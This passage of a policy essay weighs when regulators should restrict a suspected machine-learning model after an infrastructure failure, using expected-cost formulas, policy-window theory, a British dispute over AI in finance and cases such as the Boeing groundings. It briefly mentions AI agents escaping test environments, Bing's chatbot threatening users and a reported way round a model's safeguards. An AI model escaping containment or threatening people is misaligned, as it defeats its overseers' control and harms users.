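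None of the four would have required a report of the failed installation on 21 October, the one warning before the shutdown. Ortega's proposal for the most advanced AI models comes closer to catching such warnings. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write down why it poses no threat to national security, and then report within 24 hours any event that weakens one of those claims, even if it harmed nobody. An operator could adopt the idea without waiting for a law, by listing the claims its safety depends on and investigating whenever one turns out to be doubtful. One claim on the FAA's list would have been that work at a remote site can't disturb the national network.

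## Deciding whether to act before the cause is known

Investigators may need months to find a cause, and the failure could happen again while they work. Suppose a large power grid has collapsed, and investigators estimate a one in five chance that the cause was a machine-learning model that many grid companies use to schedule their power stations. A regulator can let the companies keep using the model, or order them all to switch to their fallback scheduling method until investigators know more.

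### The calculation

Let $p$ be the chance that the model caused the failure, and $h$ the weekly chance of a repeat if it did. $L$ is the loss from a repeat, $e$ is the share of that risk that a restriction removes, and $C$ is what the restriction costs each week. Restricting the model pays when

$$p \cdot h \cdot L \cdot e > C$$

With $p$ at 0.2, $h$ at 5%, $L$ at $10 billion and $e$ at 1, the left side comes to $100 million a week. If the extra fuel and staff needed to run the grid without the model cost less than that, the regulator should restrict the model.

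People tend to resist this conclusion because the model probably didn't cause the collapse. But nothing in the formula requires $p$ to be above 50%. If the restriction costs $30 million a week, it pays as soon as $p$ exceeds

$$\frac{C}{h\,L\,e} = \frac{30}{0.05 \times 10{,}000 \times 1} = 6\%$$

The regulator is deciding whether to pay for protection while the cause is still unknown. This differs from a criminal trial, where a 6% chance of guilt would never be enough to convict.

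A grid company could use the same formula and reach the opposite answer, because it would bear only part of the loss. If it expects to pay $500 million of the $10 billion, its threshold is $5 million a week. That is a good reason to give the decision to a regulator, though regulators are biased toward acting, because voters would blame them for a second blackout but few people would notice $30 million a week spread over everybody's electricity bills.

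The threshold moves a good deal when one number changes:

| Change from the starting case | Highest weekly cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| None | $100 million |
| A timeline of events cuts $p$ from 20% to 5% | $25 million |
| The collapse needed rare weather, so $h$ is 1% | $20 million |
| The order reaches only half of the companies, so $e$ is 0.5 | $50 million |
| A repeat would do lasting damage, so $L$ is $30 billion | $300 million |

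Nobody will know these numbers well in the first week. If $p$ could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, $h$ from 1% to 10% and $L$ from $3 billion to $30 billion, the threshold could be as low as $1.5 million a week or as high as $1.2 billion. That range is too wide to settle whether a $100 million restriction is worth it, but the formula can still settle cheaper cases. Having a second engineer confirm the model's schedule might cost $1 million a week, and would cover its cost even at the bottom of the range if it removes two-thirds of the risk. A regulator with little evidence should probably spend the first day looking for measures like this rather than arguing about $p$.

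### When the fallback is risky

With the model running, the chance of a second collapse in a given week is $p \times h$, or 1%. If the fallback adds a 1% chance of an equally bad collapse, switching gains nothing, even if it is free. The fuller condition is

$$p \cdot h \cdot L \cdot e > C + r \cdot M$$

where $r$ is the extra weekly chance that the fallback causes a failure and $M$ is the loss if it does. The fallback's risk applies whether or not the model caused the first collapse, so $p$ does not reduce it. An $r$ of only 0.4%, with the same $10 billion loss, lowers the threshold from $100 million to $60 million.

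The regulator can treat the companies differently. Those that have recently practised running without the model have a small $r$ and can switch at once. A company that has never tried it might do better to keep the model and add the second engineer.

### When nobody can undo the harm

A first estimate of $L$ often includes losses that people later recover. If a blackout costs $10 billion in lost output, but factories recover $6 billion of it by working overtime the next month, the real loss is $4 billion and the threshold falls to $40 million. Deaths can't be reversed, and a large transformer takes a year or more to replace because manufacturers build each one to order.

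Irreversible harm also affects the timing of a decision. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when people expect to learn more later, a choice they can't undo carries an extra cost, because it prevents them from using what they learn. Suppose the investigators will report in four weeks and settle the matter. If the model stays on until then, the average loss from a second collapse is

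$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.95^4) \times \$10\text{ billion} \approx \$371\text{ million}$$

A restriction that costs $60 million a week would cost $240 million over the same four weeks, and the regulator can lift it if the investigators clear the model. So the restriction is worth imposing, although a permanent ban at the same price might not be.

### When a restriction helps or hinders learning

Leaving the model on and watching is a slow way to find out whether it is dangerous. If ten weeks pass without another collapse, $p$ falls only from 20% to 13%:

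$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95^{10}}{0.2 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.8} \approx 0.13$$

(This assumes that any other cause was a one-off.) Over those ten weeks, the public faces an 8% risk of a second collapse, and the delay yields little information.

Switching the model off everywhere can make it harder to learn the cause, because quiet weeks afterward don't show whether the model was responsible. A partial restriction, however, can work as an experiment. In the air traffic shutdown, blocking two sites produced the best evidence in the case. With the grid, the regulator could have half of the companies switch the model off and then compare the two groups. Collapses are too rare to compare, so engineers would count near-misses, such as hours when reserves ran short. If companies using the model have ten a week and the rest have four, the difference should be clear within a month. The drawback is that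 half of the companies stay exposed in the meantime.

The regulator can estimate how much a faster investigation would save. If the restriction costs $60 million a week, an experiment that ends the investigation two weeks early saves $120 million. If the restriction itself slows the investigation by two weeks, it costs an extra $120 million.

### The case for acting quickly

The argument from irreversible harm is strong when the restriction is easy to reverse. Critics reply that restrictions sometimes do lasting damage too. A small supplier with six months of cash could go bankrupt and lose its engineers while its only product is switched off, and nobody could bring the company back if investigators then cleared the model. This objection is much stronger against a long restriction of one supplier's product than against a two-week pause, especially if the authorities agree to compensate a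 supplier whose model turns out not to be responsible.

A second argument is that politicians may lose interest before the investigators report. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the theory of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) to explain why governments ignore a problem for years and then act on it within weeks. He argued that a law passes when attention to a problem, a worked-out proposal, and a favourable political mood coincide. Such moments are short, so advocates have to prepare their proposals in advance.

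Chatham House, a policy institute in London, has applied similar ideas to a possible AI crisis. Its researchers studied the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. They concluded that a crisis leads to lasting rules when leaders agree on what sort of problem it is, some authority has a recognised right to act, legal procedures already exist, and the main parties have reasons to keep the new rules. On this view, an infrastructure failure is a promising occasion for reform because the harm is obvious and engineers have some credibility with the public.

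Bracy (2026) reported in *AI risks are here* that a panel of regulators and researchers in Dublin was less sure. Of the three kinds of shock the panel considered that might lead to regulation, infrastructure failure seemed the "least emotive", behind harm to children and cyberattacks. Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo pointed out that the biggest event doesn't always bring new rules, because timing and press coverage matter too. If that is right, an expensive blackout could open a shorter window for regulation than a cheaper failure that locked people out of their bank accounts for a weekend.

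The case for passing a permanent rule now is stronger if it would be harder to pass later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model caused the collapse. The rule would certainly pass this month but would have only a 20% chance after the investigators report. It is worth $B$ if the model caused the collapse and does damage $D$ if it didn't. Passing it now is worth $0.2B - 0.8D$ on average. Waiting is worth $0.2 \times 0.2 \times B$, or $0.04B$, because the rule then passes only if the model was responsible and politicians still care. Passing it now is therefore better if $B$ is more than five times $D$.

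The 20% figure is the weak point because people usually identify a policy window after a law has passed, so nobody has a good way to measure how long one will stay open. Advocates also have an interest in saying that a window is about to close. Kingdon's theory explains when laws pass but doesn't address whether they are any good, and a window is just as useful to somebody with an old proposal unrelated to the failure.

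Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for proof have served to delay action. They describe how companies responded to evidence about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change by calling for more research before anyone acted. To show the resemblance to arguments about AI, they print three quotations with the subject removed and invite readers to guess which concern AI. One is from a doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing an AI bill in California.

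Similar wording proves little, since someone who rightly doubts a false alarm would say much the same thing. These four cases are also famous because the danger was real. Demands for more evidence would look reasonable in a list of false alarms, so we can't judge from these four cases how often such demands are mistaken.

Casper and colleagues' stronger point is that the companies being regulated hold the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write about dangers in documents that could later be used against them in court. So if a regulator acts only on proof, a company that keeps poor logs is less likely to face restrictions than one that keeps good ones. In the grid case, the regulator could reverse this incentive by keeping the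 restriction in place until the supplier hands over its records.

Casper and colleagues also divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, and process rules govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

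The usual objection to reporting requirements is that the paperwork is a burden and leads to stricter rules later. Supporters reply that large AI developers have already promised to do much of it, and that if lawmakers go further because of what they learn, the reporting has served its purpose. The first reply is weaker for infrastructure, because a small water company hasn't made those promises, and during an emergency the engineers who would write the reports are making the repairs. But an order to preserve all logs takes them almost no work and can go out within the hour, while the long forms can wait until service is restored.

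### The case for waiting

The most serious danger of acting early is misdiagnosis. In the example, there is an 80% chance that something other than the model caused the collapse. If that other cause is just as likely to lead to another collapse, each week without a repair costs 0.8 × 5% × $10 billion, or $400 million on average. Restricting the model for four weeks prevents the same average loss, so the restriction has no net benefit if blaming the model delays the real repair by one week.

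The Iberian blackout illustrates the risk of acting before the cause is known. The popular explanation that week was a lack of inertia, so a law passed then might well have required more inertia and still left Spain without enough voltage control.

A regulator can restrict a suspected system without declaring that it caused the failure. The order can list every candidate cause, and a separate team can keep investigating each one. This neutrality is hard to maintain, because once a minister has switched off an AI system on television, most people will assume that the AI caused the failure. A regulator worried about this could impose cheap precautions against two or three suspected causes at once.

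A second danger is that the restriction will outlast its reason. The four-week restriction cost $240 million and prevented a loss of $371 million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it stays in force for another two years even though the investigators have cleared the model. That adds

$$0.8 \times 0.1 \times 104 \times \$60\text{ million} \approx \$500\text{ million}$$

and the restriction now costs about twice what it prevents. If the chance of its lingering is 1%, the extra cost is only $50 million and acting still pays. An expiry date can therefore decide whether the regulator should act at all, and not just how long the restriction lasts.

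Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that regulation tends to last longer than people expect and can be difficult and costly to change. They point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They also cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once.

But a decision to do nothing can also persist. The internet's early designers built it for a small, trusted community and left security for later. When a student's program disabled between 5% and 10% of all connected machines in a day in 1988, the courts punished the student, but the design stayed the same. By the time anyone wanted to change it, too many people relied on it. A grid company that builds its whole control room around one model may have similar trouble replacing it five years later.

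Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has made the best-known argument against legislating in a crisis. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), she observes that governments usually pass major financial laws during or just after a crisis, before anyone understands what caused it. Legislators feel they must act, so they take up proposals that advocates had already prepared. Markets and technology then change, but the political system makes the law hard to revise. Romano proposes requiring lawmakers to review such laws after a set time and letting regulators grant exemptions to try alternatives.

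Romano and Kingdon describe much the same process, but what an advocate sees as a brief chance to pass a good proposal, Romano sees as a moment when nobody is checking whether the proposal fits the problem. The best reply to her is that ready-made proposals are bad only if they were written for some other purpose. Chatham House attributes the relative success of the 2008 response partly to central banks, finance ministries and working procedures that already existed. Romano's argument is also much weaker against a regulator's order to switch off a model for a fortnight, because such an order is far easier to withdraw than the statutes she is writing about.

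In its strict form, the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might be dangerous until somebody proves it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this gives no guidance, because acting and not acting can both be dangerous. If a model prevents some blackouts and might cause others, the principle forbids both using it and switching it off. People believe the principle gives a clear answer only because they are looking at one of the two risks, usually the more vivid one.

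This argument works against a slogan but is weak against the calculation above, which counts the fallback's risk along with the model's. In later work, Sunstein defends accepting reasonable burdens to keep options open when the possible harm is irreversible or catastrophic, but warns that precautions may themselves do irreversible harm. Similarly, Winter and Bullock call the strict principle bad policy, but see little conflict between their own approach and a version that weighs the downsides of regulating against those of failing to regulate.

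So the two camps disagree more about the inputs than about the logic. People who favour speed usually think that $L$ is huge and a restriction is easy to lift, while those who favour waiting think that $p$ is small and the restriction will stay. An expiry date is an obvious compromise because it partly addresses the worry that the restriction will stay, and those who favour speed give up little by accepting it.

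### Positions in between

Some authors try to avoid choosing outright between acting and waiting. The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, named this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in AI capabilities could make it too late to prevent harm. The 2026 edition keeps the term, and the difficulty remains because AI still changes faster than researchers can study it.

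After an infrastructure failure, the dilemma is milder in one respect, because the evidence exists in logs and settings and the investigation has a likely end date. A policymaker wondering about AI in general may wait for years without knowing what would settle the question, while the regulator in the grid example needs a policy for four weeks, or perhaps forty. But if replay can't reproduce the failure, the question may never be settled, and the regulator would then have to choose a lasting policy with $p$ at 20%.

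California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, saying that rules should follow empirical evidence, and then asked a group of academics what the state should do instead. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, arguing in part that policymakers should count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

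This helps the grid regulator. A simulation in which the model's schedule leads to a collapse is evidence about $p$, even if the real logs are incomplete. Trying to provoke the same fault in a test system gives some idea of $h$. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend focusing on marginal risk, the risk a new technology adds to what people already accept from older ones. In a control room, that means comparing the model with the forecasting method it replaced, which also made errors.

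They recommend no particular law and don't say how much evidence is enough. That is reasonable in a report on general principles, but an official with a deadline needs a threshold, and $C/(hLe)$ is one way to set it.

Winter and Bullock's approach, "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy regulation for now while governments quickly build the ability to regulate well later. Companies would have to report to a government agency, whistleblowers would be protected, and officials could call on a reserve of outside experts in an emergency. The approach also includes if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. The burden on companies can be very light. Winter and Bullock estimate that one US reporting rule, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

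In the policy-window example, Parliament could apply this approach by using the window to pass a law that lets the regulator restrict the model if the investigators find it responsible. The law would be worth about $0.2B$, compared with $0.2B - 0.8D$ for an immediate rule and $0.04B$ for waiting, because it delivers the benefit if the model was at fault and avoids the damage if it wasn't. The $0.2B$ figure assumes the regulator would use the power a year later, when few people are watching.

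An example if-then rule published by LawAI (2026), the research institute where Winter and Bullock work, has the same difficulty. The rule would take effect once AI had made compliance cheap, for example when an automated tool could check a model for no more than $10,000 with error rates of 1% or less. LawAI concedes that the rule, as drafted, would not force an unwilling official to declare that the condition had been met. A trigger that anyone can observe, such as a second failure at a company using the same model, would be harder to evade.

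The "radical" part is the budget, since Winter and Bullock say that governments should spend almost without limit on this preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted could be well worth its cost. Their argument assumes a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Readers who share that assumption will find the conclusion hard to avoid. Others can still support the cheaper measures, such as a register of the models in control rooms, which would be useful after any failure.

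Critics worry that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that most of the measures they propose only collect information. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers because governments can abuse them. That choice is understandable, but it omits the emergency power the grid regulator would need to order a model switched off tonight. Their colleague Mackenzie Arnold came closer to proposing such a power in August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments at several organisations. Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, power to investigate, and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

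Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, the ability to absorb a failure whatever its source. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. A restriction on the model helps only if the model was at fault, so the formula for its benefit includes $p$. Resilience helps whatever the cause. Suppose hospitals and water companies install enough backup power to cut the loss from a blackout from $10 billion to $6 billion. If the chance of another collapse from any cause is 5% in a given week, the expected saving is 5% of $4 billion, or $200 million a week. That is twice what the restriction saves, and the calculation doesn't require knowing what caused the first collapse.

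Resilience takes time to build, so in the first few months after a failure the regulator still has to decide what to do about the model. The proposal is much more useful as advice for the year before a collapse, or for spending the money that becomes available in the year after.

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan dismissed estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI as meaningless, because there are no past cases to check them against. That objection is weaker for $p$ than for $h$ here, since investigators can base $p$ on logs, a timeline and a list of other possible causes, while $h$ for a new model is little better than a guess.

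### The British dispute over "wait and see"

All of these positions appeared in an argument in Britain in 2026, though no failure had prompted it. In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the government of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said, "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident (quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon). The committee published the regulators' replies on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

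The Bank rejected the charge. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) listed what the Bank was already doing, including regular surveys of firms, scenarios for a fall in AI share prices, and simulations of herding by trading agents. Breeden wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly and the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified".

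The two sides were partly talking about different things. Limited use of advanced AI is a sound reason not to restrict it, because $h$ and $L$ are both small when few firms depend on it. But it is a much weaker reason to delay preparation. The MPs had asked for preparation that would still have let banks use AI models. They wanted stress tests built around AI, and they wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would bring those companies under the regulators' oversight.

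A stress test can be worth its cost even if a failure is unlikely. As rough figures, suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-related failure that costs the economy £50 billion, and that testing prepares firms to avoid a tenth of the loss. The test is then worth an average of £50 million a year. If it costs £20 million, it breaks even when the annual chance of a failure is 0.4%.

The committee had asked for stress tests that would prepare firms for a market shock. Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable but described narrower work. The Bank was using scenarios to guide its own thinking and inform its wider tests, and it was adding AI to some cyber and operational tests of firms. The Bank's economists can learn a great deal from a scenario without any trading firm finding out whether its kill switch works. Breeden also wrote that the industry welcomed the regulators' flexible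 approach, but this is weak evidence that the approach is strict enough.

Hillier credited the Bank of England with "grasping the nettle to some extent" but was perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Her criticism of the Treasury seems fair, because the powers over critical third parties had been available since January 2025 and the Treasury did not use them until 10 July 2026 (Mondaq, 2026, *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime*).

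The Treasury made its first designations before the MPs' deadline of the end of 2026, but only after 18 months. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* names the four companies as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, all designated as cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, but the list includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the Treasury has met the request about cloud companies more fully than the one about AI companies.

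The Treasury argued in its defence that it had to gather evidence to make proportionate decisions. Casper and colleagues' distinction applies here, because designation mostly lets regulators collect information and check how well a provider could withstand a failure, although it also obliges the provider to manage its risks. A mistaken designation would have taken up some of the company's staff time. Regulators therefore needed much less evidence to designate a provider than to restrict a service, and some of the missing evidence was the kind that designation produces.

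By the autumn, AI agents had broken out of tests, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said these incidents strengthened the case for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. But the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote on 30 September that regulation was not "the right place to start", and that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" had to come first (quoted in The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*).

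This is close to radical optionality, and the order makes sense for rules about how a model should behave, but less sense for the points of intervention. A trading firm has good reason to build a switch that protects its own money, but much less reason to pay for one that protects the rest of the market, so somebody may have to require that one.

The Financial Conduct Authority took one useful step without any new law. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee on 13 October that it was not yet asking for new powers over AI. According to Legal 500, the authority confirmed six days later that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-misses provide the best data for estimating $h$ because they are far more common than disasters. If firms report 40 near-misses a year with one kind of agent, and about one in 200 would have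 become a serious failure in a bad market, regulators can expect such a failure roughly every five years.

"Wait and see" therefore unfairly describes what the Bank was doing by the end of the year. But the MPs' criticism was still fair about its next steps, because the Bank has not said publicly what would justify action. It could do so with an if-then rule. For example, it could announce that every large trading firm must rehearse a market-wide halt of its AI agents once more than 15% of firms let agents execute trades or make payments, or once two firms report the same near-miss in one quarter.

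Firms might dispute the definitions or stay just below the threshold, and any threshold would be partly arbitrary. The Bank would also need more frequent data, because the survey normally takes place every two years. In the 2026 survey, at most 9% of firms used agents for such sensitive work or expected to within a year. If that share doubled every eight months, it would reach 72% before the next survey came out.

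## What happened when regulators moved fast or waited

The Bank of England can still choose its trigger before anything fails, whereas regulators in the eight cases below had to decide after something had gone wrong or seemed about to.

| Case | What officials knew | Time to act | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading, 2010 | Prices had collapsed for unknown reasons | 5 weeks | Tried out short pauses in single shares | Price bands replaced the pauses from 2013 |
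| Trading records, 2010 | No regulator could see all orders in one place | 14 years | Built one database | It works, but disputes over cost and privacy continue |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Two batteries had failed for unknown reasons | Same day as the second failure | Grounded 50 aircraft | Flights resumed after about 100 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | Software had pushed one aircraft into the sea | 19 weeks | Issued pilot instructions, then grounded the fleet | A second crash came before the grounding |
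| US grid rules, 2003 | Companies had broken voluntary standards | 46 months | Made the standards binding | Regulators could fine offenders |
| German reactors, 2011 | Reactors had melted down in Japan | 4 days | Shut eight reactors, then set an end date for the rest | Germany burned more coal than it otherwise would have |
| US data centres, 2024 | 1,500 MW of demand had vanished at once | 28 months to a proposed rule | Issued two voluntary alerts, then drafted standards | A larger loss came before any rule took effect |
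| Fable 5, 2026 | Someone had reported a way round a model's safeguards | Not public | Barred foreign nationals from using it | The government lifted the order after 18 days |

Only the Fable 5 order concerned the behaviour of a machine-learning model, and that model had not caused an infrastructure failure. The data centres ran AI alongside many other workloads, but conventional equipment disconnected them.

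### Trading pauses within five weeks

Twelve days after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges had a proposal ready, and on 10 June the SEC approved a six-month trial of it. Under the trial, if the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to pause trading in that share for five minutes.

The regulators' staff did not publish their explanation of the crash until 30 September, 16 weeks after the SEC acted. The SEC could act without first identifying the cause because a trading pause gives buyers time to return whether the selling came from a clumsy program, high-frequency traders or a spoofer. An order to switch off the grid companies' scheduling model would depend on knowing that the model was at fault.

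The trial also exposed a flaw while it was still easy to fix. Within a week, a single mistaken trade at about twice the market price halted trading in Washington Post Company shares, because the rule reacted to trades that had already happened. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed price bands, which block trades outside a permitted range before they happen. The SEC approved the bands in 2012, and exchanges introduced them in stages from April 2013. The bands formally remained a trial until 2019.

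The bands had problems too. They triggered 1,278 trading halts on 24 August 2015, and the exchanges then changed how trading reopens after a halt. It is also hard to prove that the pauses or bands have prevented another flash crash, because crashes of that size are rare and a decade without one is weak evidence. The trial's clear achievements were modest. It protected investors from some absurd prices, cost little, and gave the exchanges enough experience to design something better.

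Another rule from that year shows that a regulator can act quickly and still not prevent a failure. In January 2010 the SEC proposed requiring brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange, and it adopted the rule that November. Knight Capital was already subject to the rule when it had its 45-minute failure in August 2012, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for not having the required controls. If a regulator had inspected large brokers in 2011, it might have found the gap at Knight before the failure.

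### An audit trail that took fourteen years

The SEC was just as quick to propose collecting better trading data. On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, it proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single database that would record every order for US shares and share options, from the customer to the final trade. Without one, its staff took nearly five months to reconstruct a single afternoon of trading.

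The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in November 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, after it missed the November 2017 deadline. Brokers began sending data in June 2020, and the last parts of the system were ready in 2024.

The two measures differed in much more than urgency. To pause trading in a share, about a dozen exchanges had to change software they already controlled. For the database, competing exchanges had to agree on a design and split the cost, and more than a thousand brokers had to report in one format. Many people also objected to a government-mandated file on everybody who buys shares. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring customers' names, addresses and years of birth, and a federal appeals court overturned the system's funding arrangement.

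Nobody has identified a crash that the audit trail would have stopped, so this was not clearly a harmful failure to act in time. The audit trail makes investigations faster and better, but it does not cover futures, which is a large gap. The 2010 crash began in E-Mini futures, so investigators of a similar event today would still have to combine two sets of records.

A smaller project might have delivered most of the benefit sooner. If the SEC had started with the 50 largest brokers and left out personal details, it could have had a usable record years earlier and added the rest later.

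### Two groundings at Boeing

On 7 January 2013 a lithium battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. On 16 January another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery overheated. The FAA, which regulates aircraft safety, grounded the US aircraft that day, and other countries followed. All 50 of the 787s in service stopped flying.

Investigators never agreed on why the batteries had failed, but, as with the trading pauses, the fix worked anyway. Boeing separated the cells better and put the battery in a steel box that vents smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA accepted this in April, and flights resumed about 100 days after the grounding. When a cell overheated again in January 2014, on a parked aircraft in Tokyo, the new design contained the damage.

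The same agency, the FAA, waited after Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused a program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. MCAS was conventional software that followed fixed rules, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Nine days after the crash, the agency ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond to the fault. Other 737 MAXs kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

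On 3 December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that leaving MCAS unfixed would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The House transportation committee made the estimate public a year later, and wrote in its final report of September 2020 that those crashes would have killed over 2,900 people.

The estimate is a weaker case for grounding the aircraft at once than it sounds, because it covered 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 to 45 years, and about 300 were flying that winter. For those 300 over the 19 weeks before the second crash, it implies roughly a 1% chance of another disaster. With about 170 people on board, the expected loss is 1.7 lives, or $17 million at the roughly $10 million that US transport officials assign to a life saved. If an idle aircraft costs its airline $10,000 a day, grounding all 300 for 19 weeks would have cost about $400 million. On its own figures,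 the FAA had a defensible reason to wait for the software.

The figures depended on an assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly within seconds, but there was already evidence against it. The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely with a third pilot in the cockpit. So one of the two crews known to have faced the fault had lost the aircraft. Two flights are a tiny sample, and a biased one, because the crash prompted the investigation. But if half of all crews would fail, the risk is fifty times as high, and the chance of a second crash within 19 weeks rises to about 40%. The expected loss is then about 68 lives, or $680 million, and grounding is the better choice.

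The FAA could have tested this by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with all the alarms sounding. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found that Boeing's tests of pilots had left out those alarms.

The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the next day. On 12 March the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing about $20 billion. Engineers spent some of that time on problems they would have had to fix anyway, but a short grounding in November 2018, after the first crash, would have done far less harm to passengers and to Boeing than a long one after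 346 deaths.

A fair comparison of the two groundings must allow for hindsight. There were only 50 of the 787s, so grounding them cost little, and two failures in ten days are more alarming than one crash. The FAA also acted quickly in 2018, issuing instructions to pilots within nine days of the crash. Those instructions were as narrow as the trading pauses, but they protected passengers only if the assumption about crews was right.

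### Binding rules for the grid after 2003

The electricity industry founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Its reliability standards were voluntary for almost four decades. Companies mostly followed them, because a blackout at a neighbouring company could easily spread to them. That incentive weakened in the 1990s as utilities began to compete and had more reason to cut costs.

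Two large blackouts in the western states in 1996 led to a federal task force, which recommended binding standards in 1998. Proposals to introduce them failed for years, mostly because they were part of larger energy bills that Congress was fighting over for other reasons.

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In April 2004 the two governments' joint task force reported at least seven violations of the North American Electric Reliability Council's standards, including failures to keep trees away from power lines and to warn neighbouring operators. No one could fine the companies because the standards weren't binding. The task force's first recommendation was to make them binding, and a 1998 task force had already worked out in detail how to do that.

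Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in August 2005. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), explains how the law works. An independent body (in practice NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation) writes the standards, FERC approves them, and either can then enforce them. The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, 46 months after the August 2003 blackout.

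This case fits Kingdon's theory well, since a worked-out proposal had existed for five years before the disaster that led to its passage. It also suggests that a policy window can stay open longer than advocates fear. The law passed two years after the blackout and more than a year after the investigators had reported, so Congress was able to learn the cause before acting.

Binding rules allowed regulators to penalize utilities after a failure. When a fault and an engineer's mistake blacked out parts of Florida in 2008, the utility agreed to pay $25 million. It is less clear how many blackouts the rules have prevented, because large ones are rare and the grid has changed in many other ways.

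A binding system also protects only against the dangers that its standards cover. In February 2011, cold weather disabled power stations across Texas and neighbouring states. That August, FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their plants against cold, but NERC published voluntary guidance instead of a standard. Ten years later, equipment froze again, and the Texas power cuts were far worse. FERC approved binding cold-weather rules six months later, and they took effect in April 2023.

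### Two alerts about data centres

NERC faced a similar choice when data centres in Virginia dropped about 1,500 MW of demand in July 2024. NERC established in a January 2025 review how this had happened, and PJM recorded another drop of about the same size that February. NERC therefore understood the problem fairly well, but it had no authority over data centres because its standards bind only grid companies and power stations.

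It started with an alert in September 2025 that recommended better practices and included questions about what grid companies were already doing. Most turned out to lack adequate procedures for these loads.

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest. NERC (2026) described it beforehand as a measure for the period in which binding rules were being prepared. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies:

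- collect detailed data on each data centre's equipment and protective settings
- study which faults could make many sites disconnect together
- repeat those studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use, such as from cryptocurrency to AI
- test new sites before they open, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10%
- make sure that ordinary faults don't cut data centres off
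- install recorders that capture what a site does during a disturbance
- set up direct communication with the people running it

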